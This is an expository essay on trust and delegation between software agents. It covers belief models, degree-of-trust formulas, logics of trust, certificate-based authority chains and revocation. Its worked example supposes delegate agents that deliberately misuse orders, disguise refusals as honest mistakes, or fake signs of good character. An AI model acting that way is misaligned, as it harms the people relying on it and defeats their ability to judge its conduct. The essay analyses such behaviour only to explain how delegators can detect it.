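# Competence and disposition in trust between agents, and what certificates can replace

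## What must one agent believe about another before it delegates a task?

An agent here is anything that pursues goals by acting, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program that works without step-by-step instructions. An agent delegates when it comes to rely on another agent for part of its own plan. Trust is the state of mind behind delegation, a set of goals and beliefs that make the first agent ready to depend on the second. The agent that hands over a task is the delegator and the one that receives it is the delegate, though much of the literature calls them "trustor" and "trustee".

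Computer scientists took up the subject because of multi-agent systems (MAS), in which many programs work side by side and may have different owners. The cognitive scientist Chandrasekharan (2002) observed that designers of these systems still assumed every agent was benevolent, and he considered this unjustified, especially for widely used agents. *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) had already proposed an alternative, describing the beliefs and goals that make up trust and connecting them to the decision to delegate. Its account starts with simple reliance on objects and tools and builds up to trust in other minds, which involves morality and reputation.

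Suppose agent A, a program that works for a manufacturer, needs a shipment booked. Another company's agent, B, offers to book it, but A has never dealt with B.

If A accepts, the transaction follows the pattern that Chandrasekharan calls reliance. A chooses B from the candidates, decides how much of the job to hand over, and makes a request or a contract. A then has little control over what happens. B does the work or fails to, and A regains control when B has finished. A, whose goods are waiting, bears the consequences, while B may or may not have a stake in the result. A's choice is yes or no, though the beliefs behind it can vary in strength.

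### Trust as a probability

The best-known definition of trust comes from the sociologist Gambetta (1988). *Can we trust trust* defines trust as a particular level of subjective probability, meaning the truster's own estimate of how likely another agent is to perform a particular action. The truster makes this estimate before it can monitor the action (or regardless of whether it ever could), and the action affects what the truster itself does. The definition doesn't mention minds or motives. In the shipment case, A trusts B to the extent that A thinks it likely, in advance, that B will make the booking. Gambetta adds that calling someone trustworthy implies that the probability of their acting helpfully, or at least harmlessly, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them.

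If trust is only a probability estimate, a theory of decisions under risk already covers it, and the word "trust" adds nothing. The economist Oliver Williamson drew that conclusion about commerce, where he thought talk of trust was redundant at best and possibly misleading. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, agree with the inference but reject the premise that trust is only a probability estimate.

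Their main example is an anxious father whose daughter is with a boy who might assault her. The father questions his son, who goes to the boy's school. He asks about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault, because any estimate of that probability would depend on them. He has no interest in the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that contains only the final probability can't explain why some of these facts matter and others don't, or why a promise, a contract or a course of training should change that probability.

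Castelfranchi and Falcone also point out that the same chance of success can call for different responses. A delegator may trust a colleague completely but expect failure because the task is impossible, or may think the task easy but distrust the colleague. Even if the odds are the same, the delegator might go ahead in one case and refuse in the other. The delegator can address difficult circumstances by removing obstacles or setting up guarantees, but doubts about the person require work on that person's motivation or skill.

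A defender of Gambetta could fairly reply that a careful estimator would consider evidence about honesty and ability before settling on a probability. That is true, but it supports most of Castelfranchi and Falcone's position, because an estimator needs some theory of how the other agent works to tell which evidence is relevant. They in turn accept that trust implies a probability of success. The two definitions conflict less than their wording suggests, because Gambetta describes the estimate on which A acts, and Castelfranchi and Falcone describe what A has to believe to arrive at one.

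### The seven beliefs

On the cognitive account, only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, because an agent without goals has nothing to rely on others for. A program qualifies if its design gives it explicit goals and stored beliefs that guide its choices. The trusted party can be something without a mind, such as a label printer. Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation" and list seven beliefs that the delegator holds about the delegate and the task.

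The competence belief is A's belief that B is useful for the goal and can produce the result. For a shipment, this might mean that B has working access to carriers' booking systems and can fill in the customs forms correctly. Competence is specific to the task. Chandrasekharan gives the example of a person one would trust to fix a furnace but not a car.

The disposition belief is that the delegate will actually do what the delegator needs. Ability doesn't guarantee this, since B may be the best booking agent on the market and still leave A's request at the bottom of its queue. For a label printer, disposition means only that it will run when someone switches it on. When an agent has its own goals, the delegator must also believe that it is willing to do the task, which makes such agents harder to trust.

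Some game theorists define trust as requiring a temptation to cheat. In one definition that Castelfranchi and Falcone quote, a person trusts someone only if her reliance gives him a selfish reason to let her down. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that reliance often has the opposite effect. It may give the delegate a chance to show its ability or make the task worth doing, and partners with a common goal also rely on one another. B might earn a fee and a repeat customer by booking the shipment properly. A still needs a belief about B's disposition, because it can't assume that B sees it that way.

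The dependence belief is about the delegator's own situation. In the strong form, A believes it needs B, perhaps because A has no account with any carrier. In the weak form, A could make the booking itself but believes it does better by leaving the job to B. Without either belief, A would have no reason to delegate, however highly it thought of B.

The fulfilment belief is that the goal will be achieved, in this case thanks to the delegate. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish trust *in* an agent from trust *that* something will happen. The second can exist without the first. For example, A might confidently expect its goods to arrive without knowing who or what will deliver them.

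The remaining three beliefs apply to delegates that have minds or something that functions like one. The willingness belief is that B has decided to make the booking and intends to do it. The persistence belief is that B will stick to that intention, which requires that B not be erratic or seriously conflicted about the task. An agent that sincerely accepts A's job at nine o'clock but drops it at ten for a better-paying customer was willing but not persistent. The self-confidence belief is that B knows it can do the task. Castelfranchi and Falcone remark that it is hard to trust someone who doesn't trust himself. This applies to software in at least one way, since an agent with no record of its own abilities may turn down work it could have done.

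### The formula, and the beliefs it can spare

The model also has a logical form. Let X be the delegator, Y the delegate, t the task, α the action and g the result that the action should bring about. The sign ∧ means "and", and Bel stands for "believes". In the version that Chandrasekharan reports, with the notation slightly expanded, the formula runs:

```
Trust(X, Y, t) =
    Goal_X(t)
  ∧ Bel_X( PracPoss_Y(α, g) )
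  ∧ Bel_X( Prefer_X( Done_Y(α, g), Done_X(α, g) ) )
  ∧ [ Bel_X( Intend_Y(α, g) ∧ Persist_Y(α, g) )
      or Goal_X( Intend_Y(α, g) ∧ Persist_Y(α, g) ) ]
```

Under this definition, X trusts Y with the task when X has the task as a goal, believes that it is practically possible for Y to reach the result by the action, and believes that it prefers having Y do the action to doing it itself. The last clause adds that X either believes that Y intends the action and will persist in it, or has as a goal that Y intends it and persists. The second line corresponds to competence, the third to dependence, and the bracket to disposition.

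Read literally, the "or" in the bracket would let A count as trusting B merely because A wants B to intend the booking, whatever A believes about B's intentions. Castelfranchi and Falcone require the belief in their prose, and only that stricter reading makes sense of a decision to rely on someone.

Two of the seven beliefs, fulfilment and self-confidence, have no term of their own in the formula. Leaving out fulfilment fits an objection Chandrasekharan raises against the list. If A believes that B can do the task and will do it, he argues, A already believes that the task will get done. Fulfilment therefore adds nothing to competence and disposition as the list defines them. If fulfilment is meant to cover something about the task itself, such as whether anyone could do it, the list needs a narrower definition of competence. He mentions other redundancies without discussing them.

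Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether competence includes outside circumstances. Suppose that B is skilled and entirely willing, but a strike closes the port. On a narrow definition, competence is only B's own skill, so A could be right about both competence and disposition and the shipment would still not be booked. To expect fulfilment, A would also need a belief about circumstances. On a broad definition, competence means that B's attempt would succeed in the conditions A expects, and the strike already counts against it. Castelfranchi and Falcone's wording, that the delegate "can produce/provide the expected result", is closer to the broad definition. On that definition Chandrasekharan is right, because A infers fulfilment from the other two beliefs, and listing it beside them counts the same thing twice.

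The broad sense also suits an agent deciding whether to delegate. A wants to know whether the booking will go through if B tries, and a closed port is as bad for A as a fault in B's software. The narrow sense is more useful afterwards, for finding out what went wrong. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, a later formalisation by Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, analyses the truster's expectations about the other agent's opportunity, skills, abilities and willingness. The strike falls under opportunity, separate from the other three.

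Willingness and persistence overlap with disposition in much the same way. If disposition is the belief that B will in fact make the booking, then, when B is an agent with intentions, that belief consists of believing that B intends to make it and won't change its mind. The formula's disposition clause accordingly contains only an intention term and a persistence term. When Castelfranchi and Falcone attach numbers to trust, they again derive the delegate's expected performance from those two parts. The distinction is still useful because the two fail at different times. A could test B's willingness by asking for a commitment today, but it can observe B's persistence only as time passes and other offers come in.

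Self-confidence is harder to classify. It is a belief about what B believes of itself, and it probably affects the outcome through disposition, since an agent that doubts its ability may hesitate or give up. The seven beliefs therefore reduce to two about the delegate, competence and disposition, and one about the delegator's own needs. Castelfranchi and Falcone also prioritize competence and disposition, saying that trust "in" another agent seems to consist of those two evaluations.

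In psychology, "dispositional trust" means the truster's own general readiness to trust, whereas the disposition belief is about B and this booking. Chandrasekharan describes dispositional trust as a basic attitude that doesn't depend on any particular party or context. Writers on the subject divide it into a belief that other people are on the whole benevolent and a policy of acting as if they were because things tend to turn out better that way. A manufacturer could give A something like high dispositional trust by configuring it to accept unknown partners by default, but this would provide no evidence about B, and even a very suspicious agent can hold the disposition belief about B.

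The model is also limited because its formula ties trust to a definite task, though this matters little for a single booking. Chandrasekharan points out that people who have known each other for years often trust one another across an open-ended range of situations that neither has spelled out.

### What A cannot see

Before it delegates, A must judge what B can do and what B intends, but it can see neither. B's code and its arrangements with carriers belong to another company, and an advertisement for a booking service does not prove that the service works. B's owner may also have told it to favour a carrier that pays commission, or to abandon small orders when business picks up, and a polite acceptance message would not reveal this. Asking B directly is of limited help, because the words "trust me" work only on someone who already trusts the speaker, a point Chandrasekharan takes from the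 computer scientist Stephen Marsh.

Chandrasekharan complains that the cognitive model doesn't specify how the delegator forms its beliefs about the delegate. This is a little unfair to the 2000 version, in which Castelfranchi and Falcone list many sources besides personal experience: observation, reasoning, social stereotypes, communication, reputation and outward signs. But A has no history with B to observe or reason from, so it has to rely mostly on what other parties say about B or what B can show.

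Where A can look for help depends on its relationship to B. In a hierarchy, one agent may instruct, monitor, correct and replace another, but A and B are peers, so neither can command, inspect or replace the other. B might also present an authority certificate, a signed, time-limited statement in which an issuer grants authority to a subject. Authority is the subject's recognised power to create rights of action for itself or others.

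A certificate is attractive because A could check a signature instead of studying B. Chandrasekharan finds a similar shortcut in animal signals. A peahen could judge each male's health from his dancing, his flights and the state of his claws, then remember and compare the results, but she looks at the tails instead. A tail is reliable evidence because a sickly peacock doesn't have the resources to grow a good one. Displaying a certificate takes almost no resources, so its value to A must come from who signed it and what the signer was able to know.

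## How do the two beliefs combine, and can they be told apart?

A delegator is rarely certain of either belief. A might think that B probably can book the shipment and probably will, and it then needs a way to combine these two partial beliefs into one decision.

### The degree of trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS*, derived a "degree of trust" from its component beliefs. In their paper of 2000, Castelfranchi and Falcone write it as a product. In the same notation as the earlier trust formula, it runs:

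```
DoT(X, Y, t) = DoC_X[ Opportunity_Y(α, g) ]
             × DoC_X[ Ability_Y(α) ]
             × DoC_X[ WillDo_Y(α, g) ]

DoC_X[ WillDo_Y(α, g) ] = DoC_X[ Intend_Y(α, g) ]
                        × DoC_X[ Persist_Y(α, g) ]
```

DoT is the degree of trust, a number between 0 and 1. DoC is the degree of credibility X gives to a belief. It covers both how probable X thinks the fact is and how far X trusts its grounds for the belief. If A gives 0.9 to the belief that B intends to make the booking and 0.7 to the belief that B will stick with that intention, the will-do factor is the product, 0.63.

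If competence includes outside circumstances, the first two factors merge into a single number c, the chance that the booking succeeds if B tries. The will-do factor d is the chance that B tries, and the degree of trust is c × d. Multiplying makes sense because A needs B to try and the attempt to succeed. An average would give a score of 0.5 to an agent that is certain to succeed if it tries but never does, whereas the product gives it 0.

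### Why the decision is yes or no

Trust comes in degrees because beliefs do, but A either sends B the order or keeps it. If A considers sending only half the order, it faces the same choice about that half. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore treat the decision as a threshold, where trust must be sufficient for the risk involved. The threshold varies between delegators because some accept more risk than others.

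Stephen Marsh had earlier given the cut-off a formula of its own. As Chandrasekharan reports it, Marsh's agent calculates two quantities and cooperates when the first exceeds the second:

```
Situational trust     = Utility × Importance × General trust

Cooperation threshold =            Perceived risk
                        ---------------------------------------  × Importance
                        Perceived competence + General trust
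```

Utility is what the agent gains from the situation, importance is how much the situation matters to it, and general trust is its estimate of the other agent based on all relevant past dealings. Suppose utility is 0.8, general trust 0.5, perceived risk 0.4 and importance 1, which gives a situational trust of 0.4. If perceived competence is 0.7, the threshold is 0.33 and the agent goes ahead, but if perceived competence is 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.5 and the agent declines.

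Importance multiplies both situational trust and the threshold it must exceed, so any positive importance cancels out and can't change the decision. Competence lowers the threshold but doesn't contribute to situational trust, which differs from its role in Castelfranchi and Falcone's product. General trust both raises situational trust and lowers the threshold, so a good history counts twice.

Chandrasekharan objects that Marsh doesn't specify how an agent arrives at its perception of competence, or how it knows which past data are relevant. His example is a taxi driver who has driven someone safely many times but has just walked out of a bar. The driver shows no sign of being drunk and may only have gone in to look for a friend. Most passengers would still refuse the ride, although every quantity in the formula favours taking it. The formula could account for this if the passenger lowered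 the figure for perceived competence, but it gives no guidance on when to do that, so the passenger has to do the hard part of the judgement before using it.

### Two agents with the same record

Two agents can have the same degree of trust for different reasons, and the difference can matter a great deal. Suppose A can choose between two booking agents. B1 is highly skilled but doesn't reliably try (c = 0.95, d = 0.60). B2 is less skilled but nearly always tries (c = 0.60, d = 0.95). The product is 0.57 for both, so A could not tell them apart from their records of success alone.

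Now give the outcomes values, with no delegation worth 0. A successful booking is worth 100 to A. An honest failure costs 40, perhaps for rebooking at short notice. To keep the example simple, assume that when an agent doesn't try, it deliberately misuses the order, for instance by selling the customer's details, and that this costs A 200. The expected value of delegating is

```
V = d × [100c − 40(1 − c)] − 200(1 − d)

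B1:  0.60 × (95 − 2)  − 200 × 0.40 =  55.8 − 80 = −24.2
B2:  0.95 × (60 − 16) − 200 × 0.05 =  41.8 − 10 =  31.8
```

A should hire B2, but would do better to keep the order than give it to B1. Over 100 jobs, the difference between the two agents comes entirely from how they fail.

| Expected in 100 jobs | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 60 | 95 |
| Successes | 57 | 57 |
| Honest failures | 3 | 38 |
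| Deliberate misuses | 40 | 5 |
| Average value per job | −24.2 | 31.8 |

Rearranging the formula gives V = 140cd + 160d − 200. If two agents have the same overall chance of success, each extra percentage point of d is worth 1.6 to A. At a success rate of 0.57, delegation breaks even when d is about 0.75. The 160 is the difference between the loss from misuse and the loss from an honest failure. If both losses were 40, both agents would be worth 39.8, and A would need to know only the success rate. That might be true of a label printer, where A loses about as much if it jams as if it stays switched off.

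An average can still mislead a delegator that can't absorb a bad result. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a separate limit on acceptable damage, which can rule out a choice no matter how unlikely the damage is or how large the payoff. If a loss of 200 would bankrupt the manufacturer, A has a reason to turn down B2 as well.

### Evidence that separates skill from will

The most direct evidence is a record of attempts. If A could see whether each agent tried, as well as whether the booking went through, it would expect about 60 attempts in 100 jobs from B1 and 95 from B2. Ten jobs from each agent would usually be enough to show the difference. If A accepted any agent that tried on at least eight of the ten, B1 would pass about 17% of the time and B2 would fail about 1% of the time.

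This only works if A can recognise an attempt. An agent that wants to conceal its intentions can make a refusal look like a mistake, and A would then record it as an honest failure. A's estimate of d would be too high and its estimate of c too low.

A can also get evidence from results alone by varying the incentives. If A offers a bonus large enough to make either agent try every time, B1's success rate should rise from 57% towards 95%, while B2's can't go above 60%. If A instead makes the jobs easier, B2's rate should rise towards 95% and B1's should stay near 60%. The bonus shows A what B1 can do, but not what B1 will do once the bonus stops. B1's d of 0.60 applied under the old terms, and d may differ under new ones.

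Castelfranchi and Falcone recommend gathering evidence only while each new piece improves the decision by more than it costs. In the example, if an unlabelled agent is equally likely to be B1 or B2, hiring it is worth 3.8 on average, so A should hire it. If A could find out which agent it had, it would decline B1 and hire B2, for an average of 15.9. A should therefore pay up to 12.1 per job to find out, even though both agents succeed at the same rate.

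All of this assumes that c and d are independent, and Castelfranchi and Falcone make the same assumption about the beliefs in their formula. The multiplication doesn't need that assumption if c is the chance of success *when B tries*, because c × d is then the overall chance of success, however closely skill and will are connected. The assumption matters when A changes one number and expects the other to stay the same. Suppose B1 has been attempting only the 60 easiest jobs in every 100. It succeeds at 57 of them, so A estimates c at 0.95. B1 then attempts the 40 hard jobs too, in return for a bonus, and succeeds at only 12 of them. Its total is 69 successes, while A expected 95.

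A's beliefs about c and d may also fail to be independent, because one piece of evidence often bears on both. Suppose A thinks a new agent is equally likely to be a serious business, with c and d both at 0.9, or a sham, with both at 0.3. A's average estimate is 0.6 for each, and multiplying the averages gives 0.36. But the expected chance of success is the average of 0.81 and 0.09, which is 0.45, so multiplying the averages makes A too cautious in this case.

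### Two ways to formalise the pair

Numbers aren't the only way to make the beliefs exact. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, complain that numerical models lose important properties of trust, and they build a definition from four concepts. The delegator has a goal, and it believes that the delegate is capable of the action, that the action has the power to bring about the goal, and that the delegate intends to do it. With the letters used above, their definition runs:

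```
Trust(X, Y, α, g) =
    Pref_X Eventually g         goal: X prefers futures in which g comes true
  ∧ Bel_X ¬After_Y:α ⊥          capability: X believes Y can carry out α
  ∧ Bel_X After_Y:α g           power: X believes α by Y results in g
  ∧ Bel_X Pref_Y Does_Y:α ⊤     intention: X believes Y prefers to do α now
```

In the capability line, "After" introduces what holds after every possible execution of the action, and ⊥ is a statement that is always false. ⊥ can hold after every execution only if there are no executions, so denying this means that Y can do the action. In the last line, ⊤ is a statement that is always true, which leaves only the claim that Y prefers to do α.

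Competence now covers two beliefs, one about capability and one about power, which roughly match the earlier distinction between skill and circumstances. In Herzig and colleagues' example, a seller is capable of sending a product if he isn't ill and has an address for the buyer, even a wrong one. He has the power to get it to the buyer only if the address is right and the postal service isn't on strike. They also suggest that a fuller account of power would include the agent's awareness of it, since a thief who doesn't know the combination has no power to open the safe.

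That definition covers a single action here and now. For an agent that A may need next month, Herzig and colleagues offer a conditional version, in which the delegator believes that the delegate will be capable, effective and willing *whenever certain conditions hold*. They call this "dispositional trust", though it is neither a general readiness to trust nor the disposition belief alone. They find the conditions for willingness the hardest to specify, because any of several reasons may be enough. A seller might send the goods because he believes the buyer has paid, because non-delivery could bring a penalty, or out of pure altruism. Their cases include an agent that acts when it believes the other wants it to, and an obedient agent that acts when it believes it is obliged to.

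They remark that beliefs about capability and power are typically also among the conditions for willingness. That is plausible, since few agents set out to do what they think impossible, but it counts against treating c and d as independent.

The logic clearly separates competence from disposition but doesn't represent degrees of belief. To apply it to B1 and B2, A has to decide how probable a claim must be for A to believe it. If the threshold is 0.9, A believes that B1 can do the task but not that it will, and believes that B2 will do the task but not that it can. A then trusts neither and passes up the 31.8 that B2 offers.

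Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, reintroduce probabilities. They were thinking of partnerships between people and robots, where too much trust can be dangerous, and they wanted a computer to be able to check claims about trust. They model the agents as players in a game where the players' simultaneous choices and chance determine what happens next. Each player has goals and an intention, which may change. Since players can't see one another's intentions, each has a "preference function", a set of probabilities for what the others' goals and intentions might be.

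Huang and colleagues build on this with PRTL*, a logic with separate operators for the competence and disposition beliefs. It can express claims such as "A will eventually trust B, with probability at least p, to complete the task". Huang and colleagues leave out the fulfilment belief.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the system with a small investment game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, and he then either splits the 40 equally or keeps it all. Alice would judge Bob's competence by asking whether any intention open to him gets her 20 dollars. The intention to share does, so his competence is not in doubt. She would judge his disposition by considering only the intentions she expects him to adopt, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she cares only about money, she should invest when she thinks the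 chance that he will share is above one half, because an even chance of 20 dollars is worth the 10 she already has. Standard game theory predicts that Bob keeps the money and that Alice, foreseeing this, never invests. Huang and colleagues note that experiments haven't confirmed that prediction.

The extra detail makes the logic hard to use. Beliefs and intentions in PRTL* depend on everything that has happened so far, so the number of distinct situations is infinite. Huang and colleagues show that, as a result, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a PRTL* claim is true of a given system. They also identify restricted versions that an algorithm can decide, some with a reasonable amount of computation. A designer who wants automatic guarantees about trust therefore has to simplify either the agents or the claims being checked.

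### Judging a stranger

Both logics take A's beliefs about B as given, but A has never dealt with B. One way for A to form those beliefs is to judge B by the kind of agent it appears to be, much as a passenger relies on a stranger to drive the bus because he is a bus driver. Falcone, Piunti and colleagues tested this in computer simulations in *From Manifesta to Krypta*. "Krypta" are the hidden features that determine how an agent behaves, and "manifesta" are the outward signs from which others can infer them.

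The simulated delegators had medical tasks to delegate, such as a dental operation or a case of appendicitis. Each possible delegate belonged to two types of category. Professional categories, such as dentist, surgeon and oncologist, concerned ability. Dispositional categories, such as cautious, impulsive, distracted and reluctant, concerned how the agent would do the work. A category fixed only a range for each feature. For example, dentists at the low end had a manual skill of 40 to 60, and those at the high end had 80 to 100.

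A delegator compared the needs of the task with the categories, then checked which candidates showed the right signs. It combined this with any past experience and with outside conditions to decide how much to trust each candidate, and gave the task to the one it trusted most. Falcone and colleagues compared delegators that used different strategies, and concluded that the ability to reason by category matters in open systems, where agents often meet strangers.

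The settings show why an agent's category isn't enough to establish that it suits a task. The dental operation required a manual skill of 80, which dentists at the low end of the range lacked. It also required 90 each in availability, caution and attention. Cautious agents had an availability of at most 60, and agents in the "available" category had a caution of at most 70. None of the dispositional categories met all three requirements, so a delegator had to choose the nearest match.

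A more serious limitation is that Falcone and colleagues assumed the signs were never deceptive, which is easier to accept for competence than for disposition. An unskilled agent may have some reason to pose as a dentist, but an agent that intends to abuse an order has a strong reason to look careful. In the booking example, B1 would gain more than B2 from a convincing sign of good character.

A delegator might instead infer a stranger's abilities and intentions from what it has said and done. Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study, *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, to test whether large language models can do this. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They gave the models a series of five invented conversations between a professor and Alex, who hopes to do a PhD with him.

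Each model received a definition of trust in terms of willingness, competence and safety. After every conversation, it answered questions about each person's goals, how much they trusted each other and how to improve that trust. The next prompt included a summary of its answers so that its assessment could develop over time. In a second exercise, a model played the professor or the student and planned how to build trust.

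GPT-4o's answers followed the story sensibly. After the first meeting, it rated the professor's competence as high and Alex's as moderate. It described trust as growing in the second conversation, when Alex had done what the professor asked, and as moderately strong by the third. In the fourth, Alex had missed a second deadline without asking for help. GPT-4o described trust as strained and the professor's confidence in Alex's competence as fragile, but both people as still willing to make the arrangement work. It also wrongly stated that the professor had asked for a clear methodological approach in the first conversation. Debnath and colleagues conclude that people should treat such models as sources of advice rather than absolute truth.

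The fourth conversation is close to the problem of B1 and B2, since a missed deadline could reflect a lack of either skill or effort. GPT-4o placed the doubt on skill, which fits the story. This is still weak evidence that a model can tell the two apart unaided, because the prompt listed willingness and competence as separate things to look for, and Alex had no hidden motive to uncover. The professor's response was a better test than any of the questions, because he simplified the task and asked for weekly updates. If Alex does well on the easier task, the trouble was probably skill, and the updates show whether he is trying.

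### Can competence make up for different values?

In the example A prefers the well-disposed agent to the skilled one, but people often do the opposite. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that greater competence can outweigh a difference in values. They point out that investors use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and that patients rely on doctors who spend less time on them than they would like. The paper is about when people should delegate decisions to AI systems, but its argument applies to any delegator and delegate that choose by weighing probabilities and payoffs.

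They begin with an agent that shares the delegator's values and differs only in its beliefs. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, which the delegator thinks are equally likely, and she must choose between two bets, one on each state. A bet wins 1 if its state is the true one and loses 1 otherwise, so her expected payoff from choosing on her own is 0. The better-informed agent assigns probability 0.8 to the first state when it is true and 0.9 to the second when it is true. It therefore always picks the winning bet, and her expected payoff from delegating is 1.

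To be willing to delegate *every* possible decision to such an agent, she has to meet a condition called total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If the agent may also have different values, the condition is stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that if she strictly prefers one action to another after learning the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must strictly prefer it too. They describe this as near-perfect alignment and expect real agents to fall short of it.

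Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues describe a delegator who will face a bet on rain and thinks her agent is badly underconfident. When the agent puts the chance of rain at 0.6, she is sure it will rain, and when the agent puts it at 0.4, she is sure it won't. She should let the agent decide whatever the price of the bet. At some prices she would disagree with its choice, but its judgement, though crude, is never worse for her than her own.

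Raising B1's competence can't make it worth hiring on the original terms. Even with c = 1, the value of delegating to it is 0.60 × 100 − 200 × 0.40 = −20. The value is positive only if d exceeds 200 / (140c + 160), which is two thirds for an agent that never makes a mistake. If d is below two thirds, A loses on average however competent the agent is.

The result depends on how much the delegator loses from misuse. If that loss were less than about 139, B1 would be better than no delegation, and if it were less than 40, B1 would also be better than B2. A financial adviser's fee is a loss in that range. The adviser wants something that the client doesn't, but the client loses only a modest sum and gains from the adviser's knowledge. Such examples support the claim that skill can outweigh a difference in values when the difference does little harm, but they give much less reason to hire a skilled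 agent that may turn against its delegator.

Competence can also win through what Herrmann and colleagues call "reach", the range of options and problems available to an agent. They argue that an agent with greater reach may be worth having because it gives the delegator access to better opportunities. Suppose B1 has contacts that B2 lacks and can book a faster route, which makes B1's successes worth more to A. If nothing else changes, B1 becomes worth hiring once each one is worth more than about 142, and it overtakes B2 at about 198.

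Greater reach may also give an agent more to misuse. If B1's contacts double every gain and every loss, its expected value falls from −24.2 to −48.4. Herrmann and colleagues also note that a delegator might reasonably refuse even an agent she would trust with any given decision, if its abilities would leave her facing worse decisions.

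## What does an authority certificate prove?

When B presents an authority certificate, A can verify from the signature only that a particular issuer signed that exact text. The certificate gives B a right only if the issuer had the power to grant it.

Large organisations keep changing who may do what. In *Using Authority Certificates to Create Management Structures*, Firozabadi, Sergot and Bandmann (2001) worked out rules that let many people make these changes, while anyone with the full set of certificates can still calculate who holds which right on a given day.

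### Permission and authority

The calculus separates permission from authority. A permission lets an agent perform an action on a resource, such as booking freight on a company's account with a carrier. Authority lets an agent create permissions, or give others the authority to create them.

In the calculus, an agent that may book freight but can't let anyone else do so has a permission but no authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "authority" more broadly, for all the resources an agent may reach and the effects it may produce, so under that definition the same agent has some authority.

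An issuer changes an agent's rights by issuing a signed certificate. A declaration certificate gives the agent a permission or an authority for a stated period, and a revocation certificate withdraws an earlier declaration. A declaration takes effect only if its issuer had the authority to create that right at the time of issue.

The issuer's authority normally comes from an earlier certificate, whose issuer also needed authority. To verify a right, a relying party therefore traces the certificates back to the source of authority, an agent whose authority is taken as given, usually the owner of the resource. No certificate can establish who the source is, so the relying party must know that in some other way. A carrier, for example, knows who opened the account.

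### A chain of two certificates

Suppose that B works for a shipping company whose owner has an account with a carrier. The owner lets a manager, M, decide whether B may book on the account, and M decides that it may. In a notation simplified from the original, "perm" stands for permission and "auth" for authority:

```
c1   issuer:  owner
     issued:  1 March
     grants:  auth(M, perm(B, book, account))    1 March to 31 December

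c2   issuer:  M
     issued:  15 March
     grants:  perm(B, book, account)             1 April to 30 June
```

When B tries to make a booking on 20 April, the carrier's system finds that c2 covers that date and that nobody has revoked it. The system then checks whether M had the authority to create this permission on 15 March, when M issued c2. According to c1, M did. The owner issued c1 and is the source of authority, so the search ends and the carrier accepts the booking.

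Now suppose M revokes c2 on 1 May. B can't book from then on, though its April bookings remain authorised. M still has the authority and could issue B a new certificate the next day.

If the owner revokes c1 on 1 May and leaves c2 alone, M can't create any more permissions, but B can go on booking until 30 June. This is because M held the authority on 15 March, which is all the rule requires. To stop B sooner, someone with the right to revoke c2 must revoke it separately.

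| What happens | Can M create permissions in May? | Can B book in May? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody revokes anything | Yes | Yes |
| M revokes c2 on 1 May | Yes | No |
| The owner revokes c1 on 1 May | No | Yes |
| The owner revokes c1 on 10 March, but M still issues c2 on 15 March | No | No |

In the last case, M's signature on c2 is still genuine, so a relying party that checked only the signature would let B in.

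Leaving B's permission in place when M loses authority makes sense in ordinary cases, since a company doesn't usually want to dismiss everyone a manager hired when that manager retires. But if M was selling permissions, the owner would want all of them to end at once. *Revocation schemes for delegated authorities* (Firozabadi and Sergot, 2002) extends the framework to more kinds of revocation, following an existing classification with three dimensions. Propagation concerns whether revoking a right also removes the rights that depend on it, which is the owner's problem here. Dominance concerns whether a revocation overrides grants of the same right by other issuers, and resilience concerns whether it also blocks later grants.

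The rule gives a dishonest issuer a reason to falsify the date of issue. After losing authority on 1 May, M could sign a new certificate and date it 15 March. The carrier therefore needs evidence of the date that doesn't come from M, such as a timestamp from an independent service.

The 2001 calculus also separates the date of issue from the period in which the right holds, so a certificate can apply to the past. If M had signed c2 on 25 February, before receiving any authority, c2 would have had no effect. If the owner then issued a certificate on 1 March giving M authority from 1 February, M would count as having had the authority on 25 February, and c2 would become effective. A relying party could therefore correctly reject c2 in February and correctly accept it in March. The same thing happens in law through ratification, when a company approves a contract that an employee had no power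 to sign.

### Creating a right and reporting a fact

When M signs c2, the signature creates B's permission, much as a registrar's words create a marriage. M can't be mistaken about the permission, because c2 doesn't describe one that B already had. The only thing that can go wrong is that the signature fails to create the permission, which happens if M lacked the authority to grant it.

Signing a statement that B fills in customs forms correctly does not affect whether it is true. If M signed it, M would be making an assertion, and A would have to ask how M knows.

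M could issue c2 even if B's connection to the carrier had been broken for a month, and B would still have the permission. Revoking c2 would remove that permission without affecting B's skill. The certificate also doesn't oblige B to book anything. Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that a system may perform a task accurately while acting outside its authority. They add that an automated system generates no authority of its own and can only exercise what a principal has granted. B's skill therefore gives it no right to use the carrier account.

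*Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (2023) presents a logic for transactions that rely on signed evidence, and it makes the role of authority explicit. The expression K ▷ φ means that the holder of key K attests to the statement φ. This doesn't imply that φ is true. The implication requires K to have authority over φ, which the logic writes as

```
(K ▷ φ) ⇒ φ
```

*Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* gives the example of a visa. The State Department can delegate authority over visas to a consulate, and any visa the consulate then attests to is valid. In another example, a certification authority delegates the question of whether an institution is a hospital to a health maintenance organisation, an American type of health insurer with its own network of providers.

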